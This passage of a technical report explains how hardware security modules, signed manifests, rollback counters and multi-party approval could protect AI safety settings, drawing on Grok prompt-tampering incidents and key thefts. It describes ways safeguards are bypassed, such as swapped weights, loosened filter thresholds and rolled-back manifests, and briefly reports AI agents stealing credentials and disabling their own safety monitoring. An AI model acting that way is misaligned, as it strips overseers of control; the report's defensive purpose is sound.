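# Hardware protection and multi-party approval for the safety settings of AI systems

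## Which settings make an AI system safe, and who might change them

How safely an AI system behaves depends partly on stored values and files that its operator can edit, called safety settings or safety parameters. They include the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its system prompt (the standing text instructions it receives before any user's input), the cut-off at which a filter blocks an answer, the tools the model may use, and the limits on its usage and computing power. Tamper-resistant hardware could protect these settings by holding the keys that authorise a change, and a rule could require several people or bodies to approve the change before anyone uses those keys. Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, illustrate what these protections would have to stop.

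In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the site, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok is made by xAI, which Musk owns. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could see the instruction because xAI left the prompt open to inspection, and the company removed it after they complained. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working as it should. He was only partly right, because users could catch the change only after one employee had put it into a live product.

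The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions a question about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a baseball player's salary. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently.

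xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, called the change unauthorised and conceded that it had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompts. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for code. It also promised extra checks, so that no employee could modify the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss. It did not name the person, disclose the exact text or explain how the edit got past the reviewers.

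In February one person acted without asking, and in May one person bypassed an existing review. The promise to publish prompts was also weaker than it sounds. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts on prompt text that the software developer Simon Willison could not find in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison attributed the gap to a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

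The prompt is also only one way to change a model's behaviour. The Decoder noted that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February line, and suspected further training or some other control on the company's servers. This is unconfirmed, but a company that protects only its prompt leaves other ways to produce the same behaviour.

### Four kinds of setting

Safety settings fall into four groups, which differ greatly in size, how often they change and whether a person can check them by reading. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude, and practice varies between companies.

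| Kind of setting | Rough size | How often it changes | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers or more; gigabytes to terabytes | With each model version, typically every few weeks or months | No |
| Written instructions | Hundreds to thousands of words | Every few weeks or months | Yes |
| External filters and their thresholds | A smaller model, plus one or a few numbers | The model when the company retrains it; the numbers at any time | The numbers yes, the model no |
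| Permissions and limits | Short entries, often thousands of them | Daily in a large company | One at a time yes, their joint effect hardly |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will refuse a dangerous request. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might secretly alter AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider crude damage to the weights fairly easy to detect. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are easy to see. Adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the error that developers log for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a swap, in which an attacker trains a tampered model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The new file is the right size and does not look damaged.

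Written instructions are far easier to check, since a reviewer can read a system prompt in minutes. They also change more often than one might expect. By November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted three updates each to the published prompts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, up from one each in its summer count. Those prompts apply to Anthropic's own website and mobile apps, not to the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. Outsiders mostly cannot read system prompts. The institute found that six of the eight developers it compared, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had no transparency on the prompts of their frontier systems. A product may also have several system prompts. xAI's repository held separate ones for Grok 3, Grok 4, a feature that explains posts, and the reply bot on X,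 whose prompt was the one that somebody altered in May.

An external filter is a separate model that scores a conversation and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Nobody can read the filter's weights. The threshold is a readable number, but it means little until somebody runs the filter on test conversations and counts what gets through. Anthropic did such a count for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a filter for chemical-weapons content around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from real users, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) treats that refusal rate, together with a 23% increase in compute, as a limit on the older filter's practical use. The newer system has two stages. The first uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges on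 for a closer look instead of refusing them, so it can flag more of them. In a design like this, each stage has its own threshold, and a careless change to either can weaken the whole system.

Permissions and limits control which tools a model may call, which networks it can reach, and how much computing power a job or a user may take. Each entry is short and easy to read, but the entries are hard to oversee because there are many of them and one wrong entry can undo the rest. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced recent cases in which their models entered real computer systems to misconfigured test environments that were still connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, so the people who can change a company's settings are not always its employees.

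### Who might alter them

The most common culprit is an insider who means well or is not paying attention, such as the employee behind the February change to Grok. A hostile insider, who may be motivated by a grievance, an ideology or foreign pay, has the same access and a reason to hide using it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely source of attacks, because the threat of prosecution deters some of them while legitimate access and knowledge of the gaps in monitoring help the others. xAI did not release the details of the May incident, so it remains unclear which kind of insider was responsible.

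A thief with a stolen account or access token can do whatever the owner could do. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token that had broader rights than it should have had to insert malicious code into Amazon's AI coding assistant. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the problem to that token in the build system's configuration. The inserted code contained a written instruction telling an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it to users in a released version. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, a mistake in the attacker's code kept it from running, and Amazon told users to move to a corrected version.

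The company's leaders don't need a stolen account to change safety settings. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls, and that they can pass off unusual access as a business need or put pressure on an internal review. An engineer will probably change a prompt if the chief executive orders it. Adding approvers helps less when the same leaders appoint and dismiss them.

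Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, patience and knowledge of unpatched software flaws. They can also recruit insiders instead of breaking in, which combines the outside and insider threats. The main restraint on them is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. A government with jurisdiction over the company may also be able to order a change to the safety settings by law. Ordinary criminals are much less likely attackers, because tampering with a model earns them less than extortion or data theft.

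The last candidate is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with working credentials. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models probably could not tamper with the training of their successors, but expected this to change soon. Agents have already interfered in cruder ways. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had stolen company credentials and tampered with its cloud environment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026). It also disclosed that other agents had weakened internal safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

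Almost everyone on this list has valid credentials or can get them. A login check does little to stop them, because it confirms only that the account is allowed to make the change. This is the main argument for requiring several approvals, so that a single stolen account, disgruntled engineer or confused agent is not enough to change a setting. The requirement protects less against a chief executive or a government, who can put pressure on several people at once.

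### Hashes, signatures and keys

To enforce an approval rule, a machine must be able to distinguish approved files from all others. It does this mainly with two cryptographic tools.

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. No approver could read a terabyte of weights, but an approver can compare the one-line hash of those weights with the hash in a test report.

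A hash alone does not settle who approved the file. An attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the hash in the list beside them. A digital signature closes this gap. It relies on a pair of matching keys, which are in essence very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. Signing means computing a value from the private key and the hash of the file:

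signature = Sign(private key, hash of file)

Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature, the file and the key pair belong together, but they have no practical way to make a signature with it. The check fails if the file has been altered. To guard against swapped weights, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each checkpoint and verify where it came from at every stage.

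A signature proves that somebody used the private key on exactly this file, but not that the right person used it or that the signer understood the change. A thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass every check.

### Two questions and one example

A company that can block every unapproved change may still approve bad ones, because blocking does not improve its decisions about which changes to approve.

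Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 show how easily an unapproved change can be confused with a harmful change that was approved. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to xAI's update to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that was the cause, requiring signatures would not have helped, because xAI would have signed its own update. xAI itself blamed a 7 July update to other code, which restored a set of discarded instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Checking the running prompt against an approved version might well have caught that. Approving something harmful is a greater risk with weights, because approvers may unknowingly sign a model that carries a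 hidden loyalty or the effects of poisoned training data.

Suppose a company runs a filter against biological-weapons content. The filter scores every draft answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that look more dangerous, and blocks any answer that scores 0.50 or more. The company wants to raise this threshold to 0.80, which would loosen the filter by letting answers that score at least 0.50 but less than 0.80 reach the user.

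Someone might loosen a filter for a good reason. If it wrongly refuses 0.38% of conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day turns away 38,000 of them, and some of those users will be biology students and doctors. Someone with a bad motive could make the same edit, which changes one digit in a configuration file. Outsiders caught both Grok changes because they could read the prompt or because the answers were public and absurd, but they would have little evidence that a filter had been loosened. Students who no longer run into refusals stop complaining, and a person who has just received help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

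Suppose also that the company's servers load a new threshold only if it carries a valid signature. Then whoever can use the private key can loosen the filter, and the company has to decide where to keep that key.

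## What a hardware security module can protect

If the private key is kept in a file on the server that prepares the company's releases, anyone who administers that server could copy the file and go on signing with the copy for as long as the company's machines trust the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps the key and uses it on request without releasing it. Organisations buy HSMs for explicit control over who and what can use a key, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*. Without an HSM, every application and administrator with access to the host machine may be able to use the key.

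### Inside the device

An HSM is a small sealed computer, usually a plug-in card or a rack-mounted box. It contains a processor with special circuits for cryptography, a minimal version of Linux, cryptographic software and a hardware source of randomness, according to *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* (Aumasson and Majeri, 2024). The paper draws on seven years' work with three HSM models at Taurus, a company that safeguards digital assets for banks.

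The HSM generates the key itself and marks it as non-exportable. Other machines can refer to the key only by a label. To get a signature, the release server logs in, names the key and sends the hash of a file. The HSM computes the signature and returns it, so the private key never enters the server's memory. The owner can still misconfigure this protection, because in PKCS#11, the usual command interface, "non-exportable" is an attribute that somebody has to set. Aumasson and Majeri suggest running extra code inside the HSM that halts the device if a secret key has a laxer attribute than it should.

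HSMs also separate roles. An administrator sets up the device and creates accounts, a user can sign but not reconfigure anything, and many HSMs also have an auditor, who can only read the log. The log records who logged in and which keys they used. It is particularly useful for safety settings because a company that signs a handful of changes a month can match every entry with a change it knows about, which a bank that signs thousands of payments an hour can't easily do.

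Sensors detect an opened case, drilling, or an abnormal voltage or temperature, and many devices respond by erasing their keys. *Tamper Protection*, from the French manufacturer Thales, describes a less drastic response in which the company's SafeNet Luna card locks until a responsible person clears the alarm or resets the card. Thales concedes that a thief with unlimited resources and a well-equipped laboratory might breach the physical protection, but says that the extracted data would be unreadable without the owner's password or physical access tokens. It makes the owner responsible for ensuring that no attacker ever has both the data and the password or tokens.

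A device that can erase its keys needs a backup, usually made by copying the keys in encrypted form to a second HSM. Aumasson and Majeri consider two HSMs the minimum for a service that has to stay available. They also recommend creating important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure that usually takes place in front of witnesses. Each backup must also be guarded, because a thief will target the least secure copy.

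### What the certificate covers

A buyer can't test most of this and usually relies on a certificate under FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), sets four levels of security across eleven areas, including physical protection, logins, key handling and self-tests. Independent laboratories test each product, and NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The table condenses an overview from atsec (2019), a testing laboratory.

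| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module | Keys that people enter or remove by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Separate roles, no login required | May be in plain text |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Login by role or by person | May be in plain text |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; covers and doors that detect tampering and trigger a response; protection from direct probing | Login by person | Encrypted, sent over a trusted channel, or split between people |
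| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole module; protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | Login with more than one proof of identity | As at level 3 |

At levels 3 and 4, the laboratory also tests defences against non-invasive attacks, which deduce a key from outside the device, for example by measuring its power use. At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer only has to document such defences.

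A product's FIPS validation level matters more than the fact that it is validated. For example, the cryptographic library of the programming language Go has a level 1 certificate in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), but the library is software, and the certificate marks physical security as not applicable. The certificate holds only when the user operates the library in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. Level 3 is a sensible minimum for the key that signs safety settings, since levels 1 and 2 do not require any response to tampering. Level 3 devices are on the market. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that Thales's Luna T-Series reached level 3 in 2026, the first HSMs made in the United States to do so.

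The standard was also written for a milder threat than a frontier AI developer faces. It covers sensitive but unclassified information, and lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. NIST warns that conforming to the standard is not enough to ensure that a module is secure.

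Many HSMs in use still have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, those certificates could stay active until 21 September 2026 at the latest, and all of them were scheduled to move to its historical list after that. Ivezic (2026) reported the move in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* on the day it happened. NIST still supports the use of these modules in existing systems, but under its standard, agencies should not base purchases on the historical list. Replacements are slow to arrive. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told providers who stay on a historical module to track it as an open vulnerability. These rules do not bind a private AI developer without government customers, and the change in status did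 not make the modules easier to break. However, buyers of a module with an older certificate should ask whether the manufacturer still fixes the firmware.

### Why the weights stay outside

The whole model doesn't fit inside the tamper-resistant box, though putting it there would be simpler. The largest Luna 7 network HSMs from Thales have up to 64 megabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model that takes up a terabyte would fill more than 15,000 of them. Thales launched a successor, Luna 8, in August 2026, but even an HSM with a hundred times the memory of Luna 7 would hold less than 1% of the weights.

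An HSM is also far too slow to run a large model. The fastest Luna 7 makes 10,000 signatures a second with RSA-2048, a common signature method. Each signature takes very roughly five million multiplications of 32-bit numbers, so the device does about 50 billion multiplications a second. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token (a word or part of a word) needs about a trillion multiplications per token, which would take the HSM about 20 seconds. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token and would run faster, but an answer of several hundred tokens would still take far too long.

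An HSM therefore protects a model indirectly. The weights stay on ordinary storage, an ordinary computer calculates their hash, and the HSM signs the 32-byte result. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, which is fast enough for a model that changes every few weeks. But the HSM receives only the hash, so if malicious software on that computer submits the hash of a tampered model, the HSM will sign it. Somebody should recalculate the hash on a second, independent machine before requesting a signature.

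### The signed manifest

If the company signed the weights, the prompt and the threshold separately, an attacker could combine pieces that the company never approved together, such as the newest model with a threshold chosen for an older, possibly weaker one. A signed manifest prevents this by listing all the approved settings in one short file under one signature. For example, manifest number 41 might set the filter threshold at 0.50, and number 42 might raise it to 0.80.

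| Field | Content in manifest 42 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Public chat service | Using settings approved for a test system on the live one |
| Version number | 42 | Reinstalling an older manifest |
| Hash of the model's weights | 64 characters | A swapped or altered model |
| Hash of the system prompt | 64 characters | An edited prompt |
| Hash of the filter's weights | 64 characters | A filter that scores dangerous answers too low |
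| Filter threshold | 0.80 | An edited threshold |
| Expiry date | 30 days after signing | Indefinite use of old settings |
| Signature | Computed by the HSM over all the fields above | A change to any of them |

The threshold appears as a plain number so that the approvers can judge it. Attaching the full text of the prompt would also be sensible, since it is short enough to read. It is easy to forget to protect the filter's weights. If an attacker retrains the filter to score every answer near zero, a threshold of 0.50 blocks as little as one of 0.99.

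Permissions are too numerous and change too often to fit as neatly. Aumasson and Majeri use a Merkle tree for a similar problem, long lists of users. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash represents the whole list. The HSM only has to check the top hash and the few entries on the path to the one that changes. To add one user to a list of a million, it needs only 20 to 40 entries. A manifest could include a top hash for all tool permissions.

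Before a server loads the settings, it recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the company's public key. The HSM does not confirm that the server performs these checks, so the company needs another way to verify this.

### Old versions and expiry dates

Suppose the company finds that manifest 42 lets too many dangerous answers through. It issues manifest 43, which sets the threshold back to 0.50. An intruder who can write to the servers then copies manifest 42 back. The company did sign manifest 42, so the signature is valid and every hash matches. Reinstalling a validly signed but superseded version is called rollback.

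The defence is a counter that only goes up. Each server stores the highest version number that it has accepted and applies this rule:

accept if the signature is valid, and version number ≥ counter, and current time < expiry date

After accepting a manifest, the server sets the counter to the manifest's version number. Once it accepts manifest 43, for example, the counter is at 43 and the server rejects manifest 42. The server accepts a version number equal to the counter, as well as higher ones, so that it can reload its current settings after a restart. The company had to reissue the old threshold of 0.50 under a new version number because no up-to-date server would accept manifest 41, which already contained it.

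A rollback counter has to be stored in protected hardware, because an administrator could edit one kept in an ordinary file. Even in protected hardware, it may not be safe. *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how researchers with physical access bypassed the limit on PIN attempts on AMD computers and some Intel ones. The limit relied on the TPM, the security component that many PCs use to store keys. Bypassing the limit cut the time needed to find a PIN from years to days. Like a rollback counter, such a limit works only if an attacker can't reset its stored state.

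The HSM can also keep a counter and refuse to sign a version number it has already used. Aumasson and Majeri give protection against downgrades as one reason for an HSM to store information about past requests, but they note that this makes it harder to run several HSMs. HSMs that store no such information are easy to run in parallel because each one gives the same answer. Once they keep counters, the company has to synchronize at least two devices, with little storage and slow access to it. Restoring one of them from an old backup could also restore an old counter.

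The counter does not protect a server that never receives manifest 43. An attacker who cuts the server off from updates can keep its counter at 42. An expiry date limits the damage, because manifest 42 lapses after 30 days whether or not the server has received a newer one. A seven-day limit would be safer, but the company would then have to sign 52 manifests a year even if no setting changed, and people who approve the same thing every week tend to stop reading it.

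The company must also decide what happens when a manifest expires. If the server keeps running, the expiry date has no effect, but if it stops, anyone who can block renewals for long enough can take the service down. As a compromise, a filter can fall back to a strict threshold built into the server. Weights have no equivalent fallback, because a server can't run part of a model. Expiry also needs a trustworthy clock, because an attacker who can set the clock back can revive an expired manifest.

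### Ways around the key

The main weakness of an HSM is that it signs whatever an authorised caller submits. Aumasson and Majeri list stolen caller credentials as a risk because the HSM does not filter the requests made with them. In the running example, an intruder on the release server could submit manifest 44 with a threshold of 0.99 and receive a genuine signature. The key would never have left the device, and every later check would pass.

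An HSM is still safer than a key stored in a file when an intruder steals a login. Once the company cancels the login, the intruder cannot sign anything more, whereas a copied key would keep working until every server stopped trusting it. The log would also show a signature that matches no known release. However, these advantages mostly help after the harm has begun.

A better defence is to have the HSM check the contents of what it signs. A manifest is under a kilobyte, so the release server can send the whole text instead of its hash. Extra code inside the HSM can then reject any request that sets a threshold above 0.80 or lacks approval from several people. Taurus does something similar for blockchain transactions. Its administrators sign rules that define which groups may approve a transaction, its users sign their approvals with hardware tokens, and code in the HSM checks both.

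Running such code has its own risks, because the owner has to write it in C, where small mistakes often open security holes, and it runs right next to the keys. Aumasson and Majeri also found the devices fragile. One crashed when deleting a directory whose name ended in a slash, and writing a log entry for every message froze an HSM until somebody cut its power. They also point out that an HSM may lack defenses against software attacks, even ones that ordinary computers have had for years.

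An attacker can also target the servers instead of the HSM. An engineer who can deploy code there could remove the signature check, or replace the stored public key with one whose private key the engineer holds. Either way, the servers would accept manifest 44 without the company's signature. The checking code and the public key therefore need at least as much protection as the private key, but they are harder to protect because they are on thousands of machines that engineers update constantly.

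### Flaws in certified devices

808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes several serious flaws that certification missed. In the ROCA case of 2017, Infineon chips had been generating RSA keys with a hidden regularity since at least 2012, which let attackers work out the private key from the public key. A protective enclosure can't prevent this attack, because the attacker never has to touch the device. Estonia suspended its national identity cards in response. EUCLEAK, published in 2024, was another Infineon flaw, this time in a signature routine that leaked the private key through electromagnetic emissions. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level security evaluations, and it affected a small HSM, the YubiHSM 2 FIPS.

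In 2019 Yubico recalled security keys from its FIPS series because of a flaw caused by the certification requirements. Data left over from the mandatory self-tests made part of the keys' random numbers predictable. The consumer version did not have the problem.

All of these were small chips or tokens, but large HSMs have failed too. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, then at the hardware wallet company Ledger, showed that a remote attacker without a login could take full control of an HSM model used by banks and cloud providers. They extracted all of its secrets and installed a back door that survived firmware updates. The attack exploited ordinary programming errors and a flaw in how the device checked the signatures on its own updates. The manufacturer issued fixes.

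Owners can be slow to install such fixes because a certificate applies to one exact firmware version and configuration. According to 808bits, they must choose between a patched device without a current certificate and a certified device with a known flaw. 808bits also repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch the certified mode off. The figure is one salesperson's impression, but it is a reason to ask how a company runs its HSM as well as which one it bought.

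An HSM cannot protect signatures if the signature method it uses is broken. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, December 2026) relays a remark by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used signature curve, was broken. This is hearsay without technical details, and Schneier did not think the break exposed systems in operation. A company should still be able to change its signature method, but certified hardware is scarce for the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main newer methods, and only six of those were for HSMs.

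### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

A well-known theft of a signing key shows how much security depends on the system that checks signatures. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that Storm-0558, a group it believes is based in China, had obtained a private key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. A token is a signed statement that a user has logged in, so the group could use the key to forge tokens and read other people's email without their passwords. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

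At the time of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key. It had first suggested that the key had ended up in a crash report, a snapshot of a program's memory, but later said it had found no such report containing the key. If the key did leak that way, an HSM would have prevented it by keeping the key out of the program's memory.

An HSM would not have corrected the other two failures. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing keys of this type after a replacement caused an outage, and its systems still accepted the old one in 2023. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business email accepted it because of an error in the code that checked the tokens. An enforced expiry date would have made the stolen key useless, and a correct check would have kept the group out of government mailboxes.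 Microsoft announced in November 2023 that it would move its identity signing keys into HSMs and replace them automatically.

### Whose HSM it is

A company can run its own HSM, rent one from a cloud provider, or use one built into the servers that run its models. Whom the company has to trust depends on which option it chooses.

| Type | Who has the device | Whom the company has to trust | Main advantage |
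|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's premises | The company | Its own administrators and guards; the manufacturer | On some models, the company can add its own approval rules |
| In the cloud | The provider | The provider's staff and software; the manufacturer; governments with power over the provider | No hardware to maintain |
| Inside the server | Whoever runs the data centre | The data centre operator; the device's designer; the software on that server that can call it | Protects keys that the server uses constantly |

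Aumasson and Majeri are sceptical of cloud HSMs. The customer often reaches the device only through the provider's software, may share it with other customers and can't run custom code on it, so the HSM can't enforce the company's approval rules. They also ask how a customer could tell a real HSM from a program imitating one. Biometric Update's *From data residency to key sovereignty* describes a Thales service that keeps keys and their backups within the United Kingdom, but notes that customers must also ask which jurisdiction applies to the provider.

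Microsoft builds an HSM into every new server of its Azure cloud. It says keys never appear in the server's memory, even during use, and that the device is "engineered to meet" level 3 of FIPS 140-3, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified. Microsoft has published the firmware and an outside audit report, so customers can inspect more of this device than of most HSMs, whose code is secret. Software with permission to call the HSM can still misuse a key that it can't copy, so Microsoft goes too far when it claims that security no longer depends on operational discipline.

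A device on the company's own premises is probably the best choice for the key that signs manifests. The company uses that key only a few times a month, so speed hardly matters, and the key needs the approval rules that a cloud HSM can't run. In-server devices suit keys that the machines use all day, such as the one that decrypts the weights. A cloud HSM can at least put the key outside the AI developer's premises, but this adds no independence if the developer runs the cloud itself.

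## How n-of-m approval works and how to choose the numbers

If an HSM signs for any authorised caller, an intruder with one stolen login can get it to sign manifest 44, which sets the filter threshold to 0.99. An n-of-m approval rule prevents this by requiring at least n of m named keyholders to approve each change. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five keyholders form a quorum, and two can't change anything on their own. A company can build such a rule in four ways, and an attacker has to break something different in each.

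### Four ways to count approvals

The simplest way to require n approvals is to have a program collect them. Keyholders read the proposed manifest on an internal web page and click a button to approve it. After n approvals, the program requests a signature from the HSM. This protects the key no better than before, because anyone who administers the program, edits its database or steals its HSM login can get a signature without any keyholder's approval. Checking the approvals inside the HSM, as Taurus does, avoids this.

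Many HSMs also offer a quorum login, in which the device unlocks the signing key only after n keyholders have logged in, each with a physical token or a password. An attacker then needs n keyholders' tokens or passwords, or a flaw in that one HSM. However, the quorum often unlocks a whole session rather than approving a particular file. If three keyholders log in to sign manifest 43 and nobody closes the session, an intruder on the release server can get manifest 44 signed without their approval. The company should prefer a device that requires a new quorum login for every signature.

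With separate signatures, each keyholder has their own private key, ideally in a separate device. The servers store all m public keys and the number n, and accept a manifest only if n different keyholders have signed it. They must count keyholders rather than signatures, or they will accept n copies of one keyholder's signature. No single device can approve a change, so an attacker needs n private keys or has to alter the list of public keys on the servers.

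A threshold signature is a single signature that n keyholders produce together. Each uses a share of a private key that none of them ever holds in full, and the servers check the signature with one public key.

| Construction | What is enough for an attacker | What each server stores | Does the signature show who approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval software | The software, its database or its HSM login | One public key | No |
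| Quorum login to one HSM | n tokens, a flaw in the HSM, or a session that a quorum left open | One public key | No |
| Separate signatures | n private keys, or the list of keys on the servers | m public keys and the number n | Yes |
| Threshold signature | n shares, or the process that created them | One public key | No |

None of the four helps if an attacker can remove the signature check from the servers or trick n keyholders into approving a bad manifest.

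### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method for splitting a secret. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, each possible group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open but every other scientist can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

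Shamir's own solution needs one number per person. Suppose a company wants a 2-of-3 rule for a private key, which in this example is the number 5. It picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The key is the value of the line at x = 0. The three keyholders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.

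Any two keyholders can recover the key, because two points fix a line. Keyholders 1 and 3 hold the values 8 and 14, so the line rises by 6 over two steps. Its slope is 3, and going back one step from 8 gives the key, 5. They can also recover the key with a weighted sum. For this pair the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The weights depend only on which keyholders take part, so they don't need to be secret.

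One keyholder alone learns nothing about the key. Keyholder 1 knows that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. A key of 5 with a slope of 3 fits, but so does a key of 0 with a slope of 8, or a key of 12 with a slope of 13 (12 + 13 = 25, remainder 8). Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so even unlimited computing power would not help keyholder 1 narrow down the key. Without the remainders, a share could leak information. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, for instance, keyholder 1 would know that the key was below 8.

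For a 3-of-5 rule, the company would use a parabola, which three points determine. In general, an n-of-m rule uses a polynomial of degree n − 1 with random coefficients. Real keys need a prime much larger than 17, typically one with more than 70 digits, because anyone could try all 17 possible keys in the example.

The company can replace the shares without changing the key. If it draws a new line with a slope of 9, the shares become 14, 6 and 15, and the value at x = 0 is still 5. A thief who stole the old 8 from keyholder 1 and now steals the new 6 from keyholder 2 would calculate the wrong key, 10. Shamir recommended frequent replacement for this reason. Replacement also helps when a keyholder leaves, because the company can't be sure that a former employee has destroyed their share. It works only if enough keyholders erase their old shares, since two old shares still give the key.

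Shamir also describes a way to give some people more weight. In his example, any three executives can together sign a company's cheques, but a vice-president counts as two executives and the president as three. The president can therefore sign alone, which would bring back a single point of failure if the same weights were used for safety settings.

### The moment of exposure

In Shamir's cheque scheme, each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. A signing device reads three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the device stores no secrets and therefore needs no protection against inspection. It does need protection against tampering, because someone who altered it to keep a copy of the key could then sign cheques alone without the three executives noticing.

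This problem affects every scheme that splits a key and then puts it back together. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) points out that splitting protects a key in storage, but conventional signing software needs the whole key as its input. Once the key is in a computer's memory, a software flaw may let an attacker read it. Attackers have also recovered keys from memory chips seconds or minutes after taking the chips out of a computer, so switching the machine off does not remove the danger at once. Rebuilding the key inside an HSM makes theft harder, but the company again depends on one device.

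### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature avoids the exposure because the keyholders combine partial signatures without ever combining their shares of the key. The best-documented method is FROST, specified in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. A single signer makes one by choosing a random number called a nonce and publishing a value derived from it, the commitment. A hash of the commitment, the public key and the message gives a number called the challenge. The signer then calculates

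answer = nonce + challenge × private key

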